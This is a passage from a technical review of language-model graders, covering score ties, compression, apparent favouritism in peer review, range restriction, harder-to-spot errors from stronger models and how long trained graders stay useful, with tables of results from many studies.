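Girrbach and colleagues measured ties and run-to-run changes on a larger scale, using 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. Twelve graders with 7 to 70 billion parameters scored each answer on its own ten times, with some randomness in their output. The most consistent graders gave their most frequent score for an answer in only 70 to 80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40 to 50%. The preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, but some graders also gave the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8.

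Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher. On the five-point scale, it was 50.1% for Llama 3 70B and 16.9% for InternLM2.5 20B. Most of the remaining pairs were ties, and InternLM gave the rejected answer the higher score in only 14.1% of pairs. The table separates ties from errors using the strict figures and the lenient ones, which count ties as correct.

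| Grader | Right order, 5 points | Ties, 5 points | $D$, 5 points | Right order, 10 points | Ties, 10 points | $D$, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 0.71 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% | 51.4% | 0.63 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 0.64 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 0.51 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 0.51 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 20.6% | 60.3% | 0.51 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 0.50 |
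| Average of all twelve | 33.8% | 53.2% | 0.60 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 0.61 |

Doubling the number of points on the scale cut the average share of ties from 53% to 36%. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose by 8.2, so $D$ barely changed. InternLM's strict agreement doubled without any gain in discrimination. For most of these graders, the finer scale mainly replaced ties with guesses. Llama 3 70B benefited most, with a gain in $D$ of about three points.

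Some of the apparent errors may be cases where GPT-4's preference was wrong. But this would explain why the finer scale added about as many errors as correct orderings only if GPT-4's preferences were close to arbitrary on the pairs that had been tied. That may be partly true, since tied answers are probably closer in quality than the rest.

### A bunched grader can still rank well

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with very different score distributions on research-level mathematics. University mathematicians wrote 70 problems, and the researchers collected nine hand-checked solutions to each from strong models, four correct and five wrong. Four graders scored the solutions from 1 to 10, with 64 runs per solution. Scores from OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models covered much of the scale, while scores from the two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially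 those from the larger model.

| Grader | Scores | $D$ | Top-ranked solution correct | Correct solutions found in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Spread out | 0.714 | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Spread out | 0.690 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Strongly bunched | 0.695 | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Bunched | 0.658 | 61.3% | 72.4% |

Son and colleagues suggest that the bunching reduced discrimination, but the effect on $D$ is hard to see. Qwen3-235B came within two points of GPT-OSS-120B and slightly ahead of GPT-OSS-20B. It was also the best of the four at getting correct solutions into the top five, but when it had to pick a single winner, it was right less often than either GPT-OSS model. Bunching should affect accuracy most when picking a single winner, since many solutions score close to the maximum. With only 70 original problems, however, differences of a few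 points could be due to chance.

Running Qwen3-235B once per solution would probably produce many more ties than these figures, which average 64 runs. An average of 64 whole numbers can take hundreds of different values, so solutions that tie in a single run rarely tie on average.

The Qwen3 graders also wrote far more before giving a score, about 10,000 to 12,000 tokens per run, compared with 3,000 to 6,000 for the GPT-OSS models. The graders that reasoned more bunched their scores more, as the explanation above predicts, but this is weak evidence because the model families differ in many other ways.

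### Peer review and the appearance of favouritism

Scientific peer review tests graders on long documents whose quality varies widely. No gold labels exist, so researchers compare the models' ratings with those of human reviewers or with conference decisions. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text AI-assisted if that share exceeded 15%.

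At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. On a ten-point scale, they scored these papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. This 0.38-point gap persisted when Sharma and colleagues controlled for research area.

Most of AI-assisted reviews' apparent favour towards AI-assisted papers disappeared in comparisons of reviews of the same paper, shrinking to 0.10 points (p = 0.058) among the 10,945 papers that had both AI-assisted and human reviews. AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers in general 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and good papers about the same. This leniency looked like favour towards AI-assisted papers because those papers were more common among the weak ones. They made up 6.2% of papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower and 2.2% of those rated 8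 or higher.

Some favouritism may remain for middling papers. Regressions limited to papers rated 5 or 6 still show about 0.5 extra points for AI-assisted papers. Comparisons within the same paper show differences of only +0.08 and −0.09 in those two groups, neither distinguishable from zero. But each comparison rests on fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

A person chose the final rating in these reviews, so Sharma and colleagues isolated the model by having GPT-4o write entire reviews. It rated almost every paper between 6 and 7, whatever human reviewers thought of it. Compressing ratings this way makes a grader appear to favour the group that humans rate lower. Human reviews gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. A grader that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human ratings by 2.35 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.38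 for the rest, so it would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points even though it ignored the text. GPT-4o's apparent favouritism at ICLR 2025 was 0.63 points, and it vanished among accepted papers, where quality varied less between the two groups.

GPT-4o's generosity as a reviewer was not a fixed trait, since the model was harsh in a different role. When it was given the human reviews of 230 papers and told to write the summary review that recommends a decision, it recommended accepting 44 of the papers, whereas the conference had accepted 107.

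Newer models compress scores less severely in the one comparable test. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports how GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The sample, matched by topic, contained 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks, the higher honour. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, with medians of 6 against 4 for GPT-5.4 and Claude and 8 against 6 for Gemini. None reliably rated talks above posters, though human reviewers did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. No model used either end of the scale.

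This comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. The human score for each paper is an average of several reviews, which reduces noise and allows fractional scores, while each model wrote only one review per paper. The conference also used the human ratings to choose which papers got talks, so the link between the two is partly a result of the selection process. Score compression, noise and a real difference in preferences may all contribute to the models' failure to separate talks from posters.

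Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, likewise found that ratings in 11,000 reviews by five models were higher and less variable than human ones. GPT-5, the strongest of the five, still agreed with human panels slightly more than human reviewers agreed with one another. On a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.36 for ICLR and 0.26 for the conference NeurIPS, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 for human reviewers. However, the reviewed papers date from 2021 to 2025, and GPT-5 may have seen some of the original reviews in training. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 for that reason.

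### Essays with and without compression

Essay scores can be used to check for a statistical artifact that affects much of this evidence. On Brazilian school-leaving essays, scored out of 1,000, the graders in Sunkavalli's study averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. These gaps suggest severe compression, although regression to the mean would make even a perfect grader's scores look compressed, because human scores also contain errors. The essays with the highest human scores include many that the reader happened to overrate, and an accurate grader would score those lower. Similarly, an accurate grader would give higher scores to the many underrated essays among those with the lowest human scores.

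Sunkavalli tested eleven model graders on four sets of English essays that two trained readers had scored independently, sorting the essays by one reader's score and comparing each grader with the other reader. On two of the sets, all eleven graders fell further below the second reader as the first reader's scores rose. The median slope was −0.72 points on a range of 5 in one set and −3.28 on a range of 12 in the other. The two human readers did not show this pattern between themselves. On the third set, the graders did not compress the differences between weak and strong essays. On the fourth, made up of long narratives, they stretched those differences, with a median slope of +2.04 on a range of 25.

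The analysis was exploratory, so the exact slopes deserve less weight than the contrast between the sets. The same graders compressed their scores on some essay tasks and stretched them on others, so compression is not a constant property of these models. The compressed scores were also low. On the set with a range of 12, the graders' average scores were 24 to 39% of the range below those of the human readers.

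### Whether compression grows with capability

In the twelve-grader study, larger models in a family give tied scores more often in some cases and less often in others, depending on the family and the scale. If capability caused compression, the larger models should tie more often.

| Family | Smaller and larger model | Ties, 5 points | Ties, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B and 70B | 43% and 43% | 23% and 27% |
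| Qwen3 | 14B and 32B | 47% and 51% | 31% and 28% |
| Selene | 8B and 70B | 59% and 44% | 45% and 34% |

The mathematics study has the clearest example of bunching that grows with model size, with Qwen3-235B bunching more than Qwen3-30B. But Qwen3-235B also ranked solutions better on every measure in the table above, so its discrimination was not worse. The GPT-OSS models show that a capable grader need not bunch on the same task.

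Kim and colleagues measured discrimination on answers to questions with known solutions, though not how bunching changes with capability. The AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.888 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and from 0.916 to 0.930 between the two GPT-OSS models. It was almost flat across three sizes of Gemma 3 and three of Qwen3. Pooling answers to different questions may inflate these figures, but none of these families shows the loss that the fixed-answer claim predicts.

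GPT-4o's ratings were flat, while GPT-5.4's medians differed by two points. This suggests that compression has decreased across generations, though the papers, prompts and rating scales all differed. A laboratory that sees more ties with each new grader should also check whether the new policy's answers are themselves closer in quality.

Prompts matter at least as much as size. *PRAIB* compared five models' ratings under a minimal prompt and under one with the conference's detailed guidelines. Only GPT-5's ratings agreed meaningfully across the two prompts. For the other four models, agreement was near zero or negative. Averaging over many runs seems to reduce this problem. When Son and colleagues replaced their ten-point prompt with a seven-point or a yes-or-no version, the GPT-OSS graders' averaged scores ranked solutions in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.9.

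### Remedies

Widening the scale is the easiest change to make but the least reliable. When Wang and colleagues widened it from nine points to 99, Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. A likely reason is that models give certain numbers more often than others. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to score from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, with small graders on several datasets, and each range was best in at least one setting. Developers therefore have to choose a scale by testing it on labelled answers.

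Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer made its scores far more consistent across scoring scales. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed from the reference scale by more than ten points out of 100 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. But with this instruction, the grader gave the maximum to 95.4% of the answers. The instruction helps when scores from different scales have to match, but it may make ties more common.

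Giving a grader explicit criteria can move its ratings closer to human ones or further away. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open models rate 1,500 papers with and without official conference guidelines. The NeurIPS guidelines brought the ratings closest to human ones, reducing the typical error (the root mean squared difference) from 3.1–3.9 points to 2.1–2.7. Checklists that a model had extracted from human reviews worked less well, and the ratings got worse when the grader had to add or subtract a point for each item. With one checklist scored this way, DeepSeek-R1-32B's error rose from 3.13 to 4.26.

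These errors are a poor measure of discrimination. Individual human ratings at ICLR have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the averages that Li and colleagues used as a standard vary less than that. A grader that gave every paper the same score, equal to the overall human average, would therefore have a smaller error than any of their graders, although it could not tell any two papers apart. Rescaling compressed scores to match human ones can also improve accuracy without improving the ranking. In Sunkavalli's study, a linear correction fitted to 100 essays with human scores cut the typical error from 191 to 154 points out of 1,000, but such a correction cannot separate essays that already share a score.

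If scores bunch because graders have nothing to compare an answer with, a reference answer should help. None of the experiments above tests this by changing only whether the grader has a reference. Son and colleagues tested a related idea for cases where the solution is unknown. They placed each candidate solution in the prompt, had a model solve similar problems with known answers, and used its success rate as the candidate's score. For GPT-OSS-120B, $D$ rose from 0.714 to 0.796. Qwen3-235B improved much less, from 0.695 to 0.714, although its scores were the most bunched and so seemed to have the most room to improve. The method also needs suitable related problems, which rarely exist outside mathematics and similar fields.

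Pairwise comparison lets a grader see both answers together, but a weak grader may not be able to use the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o without reasoning on RewardBench. It was right on 90.5% of pairs when it compared the answers side by side, and on 88.0% when it scored them separately and the means were compared. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B did better with separate scores, with 81.6% accuracy against at most 75.4% for pairwise comparison. On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well both ways, which suggests that score compression was not what limited its accuracy.

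Probability-weighted scores have the broadest support. The mean of the model's score distribution beat the mode in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and in most of Liu and colleagues' valid runs. Girrbach and colleagues report gains of up to five points in average pairwise accuracy over printed ten-point scores with ties broken at random. The method needs almost no extra resources where a developer can read the model's probabilities. It failed for Prometheus, which did not follow the required format, and worked poorly for Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities were badly calibrated. In both cases, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations recovered a useful score, so the activations held more information about the answers than the output probabilities did.

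When a grader reasons at length, or its developer does not expose the probabilities, users can instead average the printed scores from several runs. Son and colleagues found that the average of eight runs was usually within half a point of the 64-run average on their scale. That is close enough for a grader that uses the whole scale, but if a grader scores nearly everything between 9 and 10, a half-point error can reverse the order of most pairs. These graders, which need averaging most, therefore also require the most runs.

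## How better answers make grading harder

Averaging several runs can recover a ranking that a grader's printed scores don't show, but it helps much less when the answers really are close in quality. The moving-answer claim is that when a laboratory replaces both its grader and its policy, measured discrimination can fall even if the new grader is better, because the new answers may differ less in quality and contain errors that are harder to spot.

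### Range restriction

Suppose that a grader's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error. Test designers define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality among the graded answers and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the grader's error. If an old grader with an error of 1 scores old answers with a quality spread of 2, its reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If a new grader with an error of 0.5 scores new answers with a spread of 0.5, its reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The new grader is twice as precise and looks worse. This is range restriction, a fall in measured reliability that comes from the answers being closer in quality.

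Discrimination falls for the same reason. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a grader with reliability $r$ correctly orders a fraction $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{r})/\pi$ of random pairs. The table gives the reliability and this fraction for all four combinations.

| | Old answers, spread 2 | New answers, spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader, error 1 | 0.80 (85% of pairs) | 0.20 (65%) |
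| New grader, error 0.5 | 0.94 (92%) | 0.50 (75%) |

Accuracy drops from 85% to 75% along the diagonal, even though the new grader does better in both columns, because the new answers are harder to rank. But picking the wrong one also matters less, because the new answers differ less in quality.

With right-or-wrong labels, the mix of answers has a similar effect. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its verdicts correlate with the truth at 0.70 when the policy is right half the time, but at 0.45 when the policy is right 95% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases.

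### Reliability figures partly describe the answers

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured how far range restriction can move a common reliability statistic. The study used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, assembled from prepared sentences so that the correct verdict on every item of a ten-item checklist was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which checklist items each answer contained. It gave usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of its item verdicts were wrong.

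The statistic was the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which needs no gold labels. For a checklist of $K$ items,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. It is high when some answers pass most items and others pass few. The grader's verdicts gave 0.5223 and the gold labels gave 0.5231, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable than this one. The match was partly luck. Scattering the same number of errors at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the real errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again.

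Zhu then simulated graders with the same 4.72% error rate on sets of answers that varied in quality by different amounts. KR-20 rose from 0.01 for answers of equal underlying quality to 0.68 for the most varied set. Grader errors had a much smaller effect at realistic rates. Raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04 on the most varied set. KR-20 was about the same for a grader that was wrong on 20% of items in that set (0.457) as for one that was wrong on 10% in a less varied set (0.451).

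The proposed check is to compute every reliability coefficient on the gold labels too. If a laboratory's coefficient falls between generations and the gold-label figure falls by a similar amount, the answers are enough to explain the drop. The experiment used one grader and artificial answers, but the coefficient's dependence on spread follows from its formula and would hold for any grader. This dependence also makes fixed cut-offs risky. Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot serve as a grader, but Zhu objects that their figure also depends on the spread of the samples.

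Graders can be highly reliable without being accurate. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 small open models and eight people. The model panel had a reliability of 0.948 and the human panel 0.859, but their estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The model panel had more than twice as many raters, which averages out more noise, and any error that most of the models shared would have counted as quality. With only the larger models and the three human experts, the correlation rose to 0.69.

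### Subtler errors

Better policies also make different mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15 models, each serving as both policy and grader. They were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one in general knowledge and three in reasoning. Every model answered each question 64 times. The graders saw up to eight of those answers, without the solution, and wrote an explanation followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect.

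A strong policy mostly fails on hard questions, so comparing all wrong answers would not separate the effect of subtler errors from the effect of harder questions. To measure error detection, the team kept only questions that every policy had got wrong at least once, and randomly chose one wrong answer per question from each policy. They repeated this sampling eight times and averaged the results.

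Graders caught far fewer errors as the models they graded improved. On the same mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same family, and shared errors may have made this drop steeper. But nearly all the graders showed the trend in all three subject areas. It also persisted with a larger grader, Qwen3-235B, with two Qwen3 graders that reasoned at length, and with prompts that told the grader to solve the question first or check the answer step by step.

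One example is a question that asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. When grading this answer, Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o omitted the case where both pick 2 and reasoned consistently from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer and repeated the false premise in its explanation, even though it had reached 13/18 when grading Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

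To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Stronger policies had surface errors in a smaller share of their wrong answers. This fits the fall in detection, although GPT-4.1-mini may miss contradictions in well-organised text, which would exaggerate the trend.

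Mistakes in the benchmarks' solutions could also exaggerate that fall. If a listed solution is wrong, a strong policy's correct answer may be marked wrong, and a grader that accepts it then seems to have missed an error. This is unlikely to explain much of the result. About three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposedly wrong answers would have to be right for mislabelling alone to raise the false-acceptance rate from 32% to 83%, even if the grader accepted every mislabelled answer.

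*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer graders. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged answers from seven policies, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and could see each policy's written reasoning. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate policies tended to be among the hardest to grade, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to judge correctly. The comparison did not hold the questions constant across policies, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

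The same study followed two small models through training. Before preference training, which rewards the kind of answer that people or models prefer, the graders caught 71.7% of the wrong grade-school mathematics answers from Tulu 3.1 8B that had fooled them when they saw only the final result. After preference training, they caught 60.2%. More convincing prose is a plausible reason for the decline, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

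### Leniency and discrimination

A rising false-acceptance rate does not by itself show that a grader has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it may be passing more answers of every kind. Zhou and colleagues found that graders did accept slightly more right answers from stronger policies, but not enough to make up for the additional wrong answers they accepted. Even if Qwen2.5-72B had accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.585. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it would have reached 0.69 by accepting just 70% of the right ones.

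But these figures come from yes-or-no verdicts, and a grader that ranks answers well can still give wrong verdicts if its pass mark is badly placed. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) also found that false acceptances rise with the strength of the policy on three code benchmarks. For graders that give scores, Iyengar attributes the rise to a badly calibrated pass mark. Raising the pass mark for each new policy may therefore recover some of the lost discrimination. *Variation in Verification* cannot show how much, because its graders gave no scores.

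Until someone adjusts the pass mark, the loss makes graders much less useful as filters. Suppose a developer samples many answers and returns a random one of those the grader accepts. As Iyengar shows, the chance that this answer is right approaches

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot x}{\text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FAR}\cdot(1-x)},$$

where $x$ is the share of the policy's answers that are right. For a weak policy with $x$ = 0.5, a TPR of 0.9 and an FAR of 0.32, filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 74%. For a strong policy with $x$ = 0.8, a TPR of 0.98 and an FAR of 0.83, it raises it from 80% to only about 83%. The false-acceptance rates are those of Qwen2.5-72B, and the other numbers are invented.

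Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used GPT-4o as a filter, with weak and medium policies gaining most. Filtering can make two policies look more alike than they are. On 181 mathematics questions of moderate difficulty, the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5.

### Whether a stronger grader makes up the difference

Graders need not lose discrimination if they improve fast enough to keep up with the answers. Across all questions in *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more problems were also better graders, and the relationship was nearly linear. The results are less encouraging when the questions are split by difficulty.

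On questions of medium difficulty, grading improved steadily with problem-solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics questions, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 to 0.7. In one band of hard questions, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they graded almost equally well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest questions, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem can evidently still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

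Hard questions also cause graders to reject right answers, because many graders solve the problem themselves, compare results, and sometimes get it wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard questions. On multiple-choice questions, this method can push a grader below chance. Suppose there are three options and the grader always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the policy picked the same option. If the wrong choices are random, that happens half the time, so the grader's balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for chance.

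Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared on very easy questions, on very hard ones and on the answers of strong policies. Neither grader helped much in these cases, and filtering a strong policy's answers gained at most about 10 points. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest policy, both graders caught fewer than half the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the right answers.

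So the graders' gains were smallest where the policies were strongest. This is the best evidence for the moving-answer claim, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B are from 2024, and the result may not hold for later graders with long reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed more errors in proofs than frontier models did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. The rates at which the two groups rejected sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. A set of 12 grading prompts made the small models much better at finding errors, which suggests that part of their disadvantage came from how they searched.

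### How long a trained grader stays useful

Developers often train a grader on labelled answers from existing policies, then keep using it on new ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) with a weak and a strong group of policies. The weak policies solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the strong policies, which were mostly newer, solved 42 to 50%. The researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same policy, using the same questions for both groups.

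They trained three base models as graders, on answer pairs from either the weak or the strong policies. They used three methods: imitating GPT-4o's correct verdicts and explanations, preference training that contrasted those with incorrect ones, and a combination of both. A grader got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the combined method's results on about 2,500 pairs per column, from questions outside the training set.

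| Base model | Trained on answers from | Accuracy on weak policies | Accuracy on strong policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no training | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak policies | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong policies | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | no training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B | weak policies | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B | strong policies | 58.8% | 60.9% |
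| Mistral-24B | no training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-24B | weak policies | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B | strong policies | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All graders trained on weak policies' answers did worse on strong policies' answers, by 3 to 6 points. Part of that decline comes from unfamiliar answers and part from errors that are harder to spot. The untrained graders had not been fitted to either group's answers, but they also lost 3 to 5 points, which suggests that the errors were harder to spot. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the untrained graders lost only about 1.4 points.

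These losses are far smaller than the fall in error detection in *Variation in Verification*. The studies used different policies and graders, and the untrained graders could not get much worse because some were already near chance. But pairwise grading may also help preserve discrimination. If a grader is more lenient towards a strong policy's style, that leniency applies to both answers in a pair and need not change their order. This would fit Iyengar's explanation that the pass mark causes the problem.

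Graders kept up with stronger policies when they were retrained on them. The test of the moving-answer claim is whether a grader trained and tested on strong policies is less accurate than one trained and tested on weak policies. Accuracy went from 71.4% with weak policies to 71.1% with strong ones for Mistral-24B, and from 56.7% to 60.9% for Ministral-8B. Across both sets of questions and various base models and training methods, accuracy rose in 12 of 15 such comparisons and fell in three. Most of the changes are within the margin of error of roughly 2.7 points, so the safest reading is that discrimination held steady. The largest fall was 3.9 points, for Llama-3.1-8B trained with imitation alone.

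Training a new grader improved accuracy on strong policies' answers more than updating an old one. With preference training alone, graders trained from scratch on those answers beat the old graders on them by 7.0 points for Llama, 4.3 for Ministral and 4.4 for Mistral-24B. Training the old graders further on the same answers gave gains of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points. Singh and colleagues describe continued training as the more balanced option because accuracy differs less between the two groups of answers.

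New questions can lower a trained grader's score more than new answers do. Mistral-24B, trained on strong policies with the combined method, scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% on new answers to unfamiliar questions. A lab that updates its benchmark and its policy together could easily attribute a drop in the grader's score to the policy's answers when the new questions caused it.

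Retraining also needs gold labels for the new answers, which were available here because every question had a known solution. The experiment therefore shows that graders can keep up when answers can be checked, but it doesn't test whether they can when the people labeling the new answers struggle to judge them.

### Separating the causes

A crossed design can tell these explanations apart. The old and new graders each score both the old and new policies' answers to the same questions, and every answer has a gold label. The invented figures below show the results each cause would produce on its own. In every row, a lab that grades each policy with the grader from the same generation would see discrimination fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

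| Cause | Old grader, old answers | Old grader, new answers | New grader, old answers | New grader, new answers | New grader, new answers, matched gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader decline | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Range restriction | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Harder errors | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the grader has declined, the new grader does worse on the old answers too. If the answers are responsible for the drop, both graders do worse on the new ones. The four basic combinations of grader and answers cannot show whether the new answers are closer together in quality (range restriction) or have errors that are harder to see. The last column therefore uses only pairs of new answers whose gap in quality, according to the gold labels, matches the typical gap between old answers. Discrimination recovers on these pairs if range restriction was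 the only problem, and stays low if the errors are harder to see. With right-or-wrong labels, every pair has the same gap, so a drop on the new answers means their errors are harder to see.

Real results will usually mix these patterns, and the new grader will often be better on both sets. If discrimination is low only when the new grader scores the new answers, a likely explanation is that the new grader and the new policy make the same errors.

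The comparison should use answers to the same question, since pooling questions can inflate the result. In one of Iyengar's software-engineering datasets, the AUROC was 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks. Scores are also better than verdicts for this comparison, since a grader's strictness can change with the material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 graded coding agents strictly, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but graded research reports leniently, accepting near matches.

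*Variation in Verification* already crosses 15 graders with 15 policies, although it orders models by ability rather than generation. Its results mostly resemble the row for harder errors, with graders improving somewhat as they become more capable. The shelf-life experiment also has all four combinations, but its old and new graders share a base model and differ only in their training data, so it cannot show what happens when the grader becomes more capable.

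There appears to be no published test of the full design on 2026 models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it had six models each judge the same wrong answers, produced by all six, to questions about medical images. It then used a statistical model to separate each grader's leniency from how easily each policy's errors passed. But that part of the study used only wrong answers, so it cannot measure discrimination, and it did not compare model generations.

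In the rubric study, the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. If some answers were too hard for any grader, the three should have failed together more often. Many of their errors therefore seem to depend on the particular grader, and a second grader from another company might catch them.

A laboratory that has kept its old grader and old answers could run the crossed test at modest cost. The test measures how much more discrimination the new grader loses than the old one when both switch from the old answers to the new ones. If discrimination is around 0.8, estimating this difference to within five percentage points takes about 1,000 labelled pairs for each of the four combinations of grader and answers.

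## Preference for fluent and well-presented answers

Answers that are close in quality can still differ in wording, length and layout, and these differences can change a grader's verdict. If the content stays the same, such a change is a bias. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define an unbiased grader by its expected score. If $x'$ is a rewrite of answer $x$ that keeps its facts and its logic, then

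$$\mathbb{E}[S(x')] = \mathbb{E}[S(x)].$$

This definition is too strict for some tasks, because clear writing is often part of what makes an answer good. A grader checking a sum should ignore the layout, but one judging how useful an explanation is should prefer the version that readers find easier to follow. For open-ended questions, the practical test is whether the grader prefers a presentation more strongly than people do.

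A presentation bias can lower $D$, but it can also raise it if better answers tend to be better presented.

### Predictable text

One proposed cause is that graders favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

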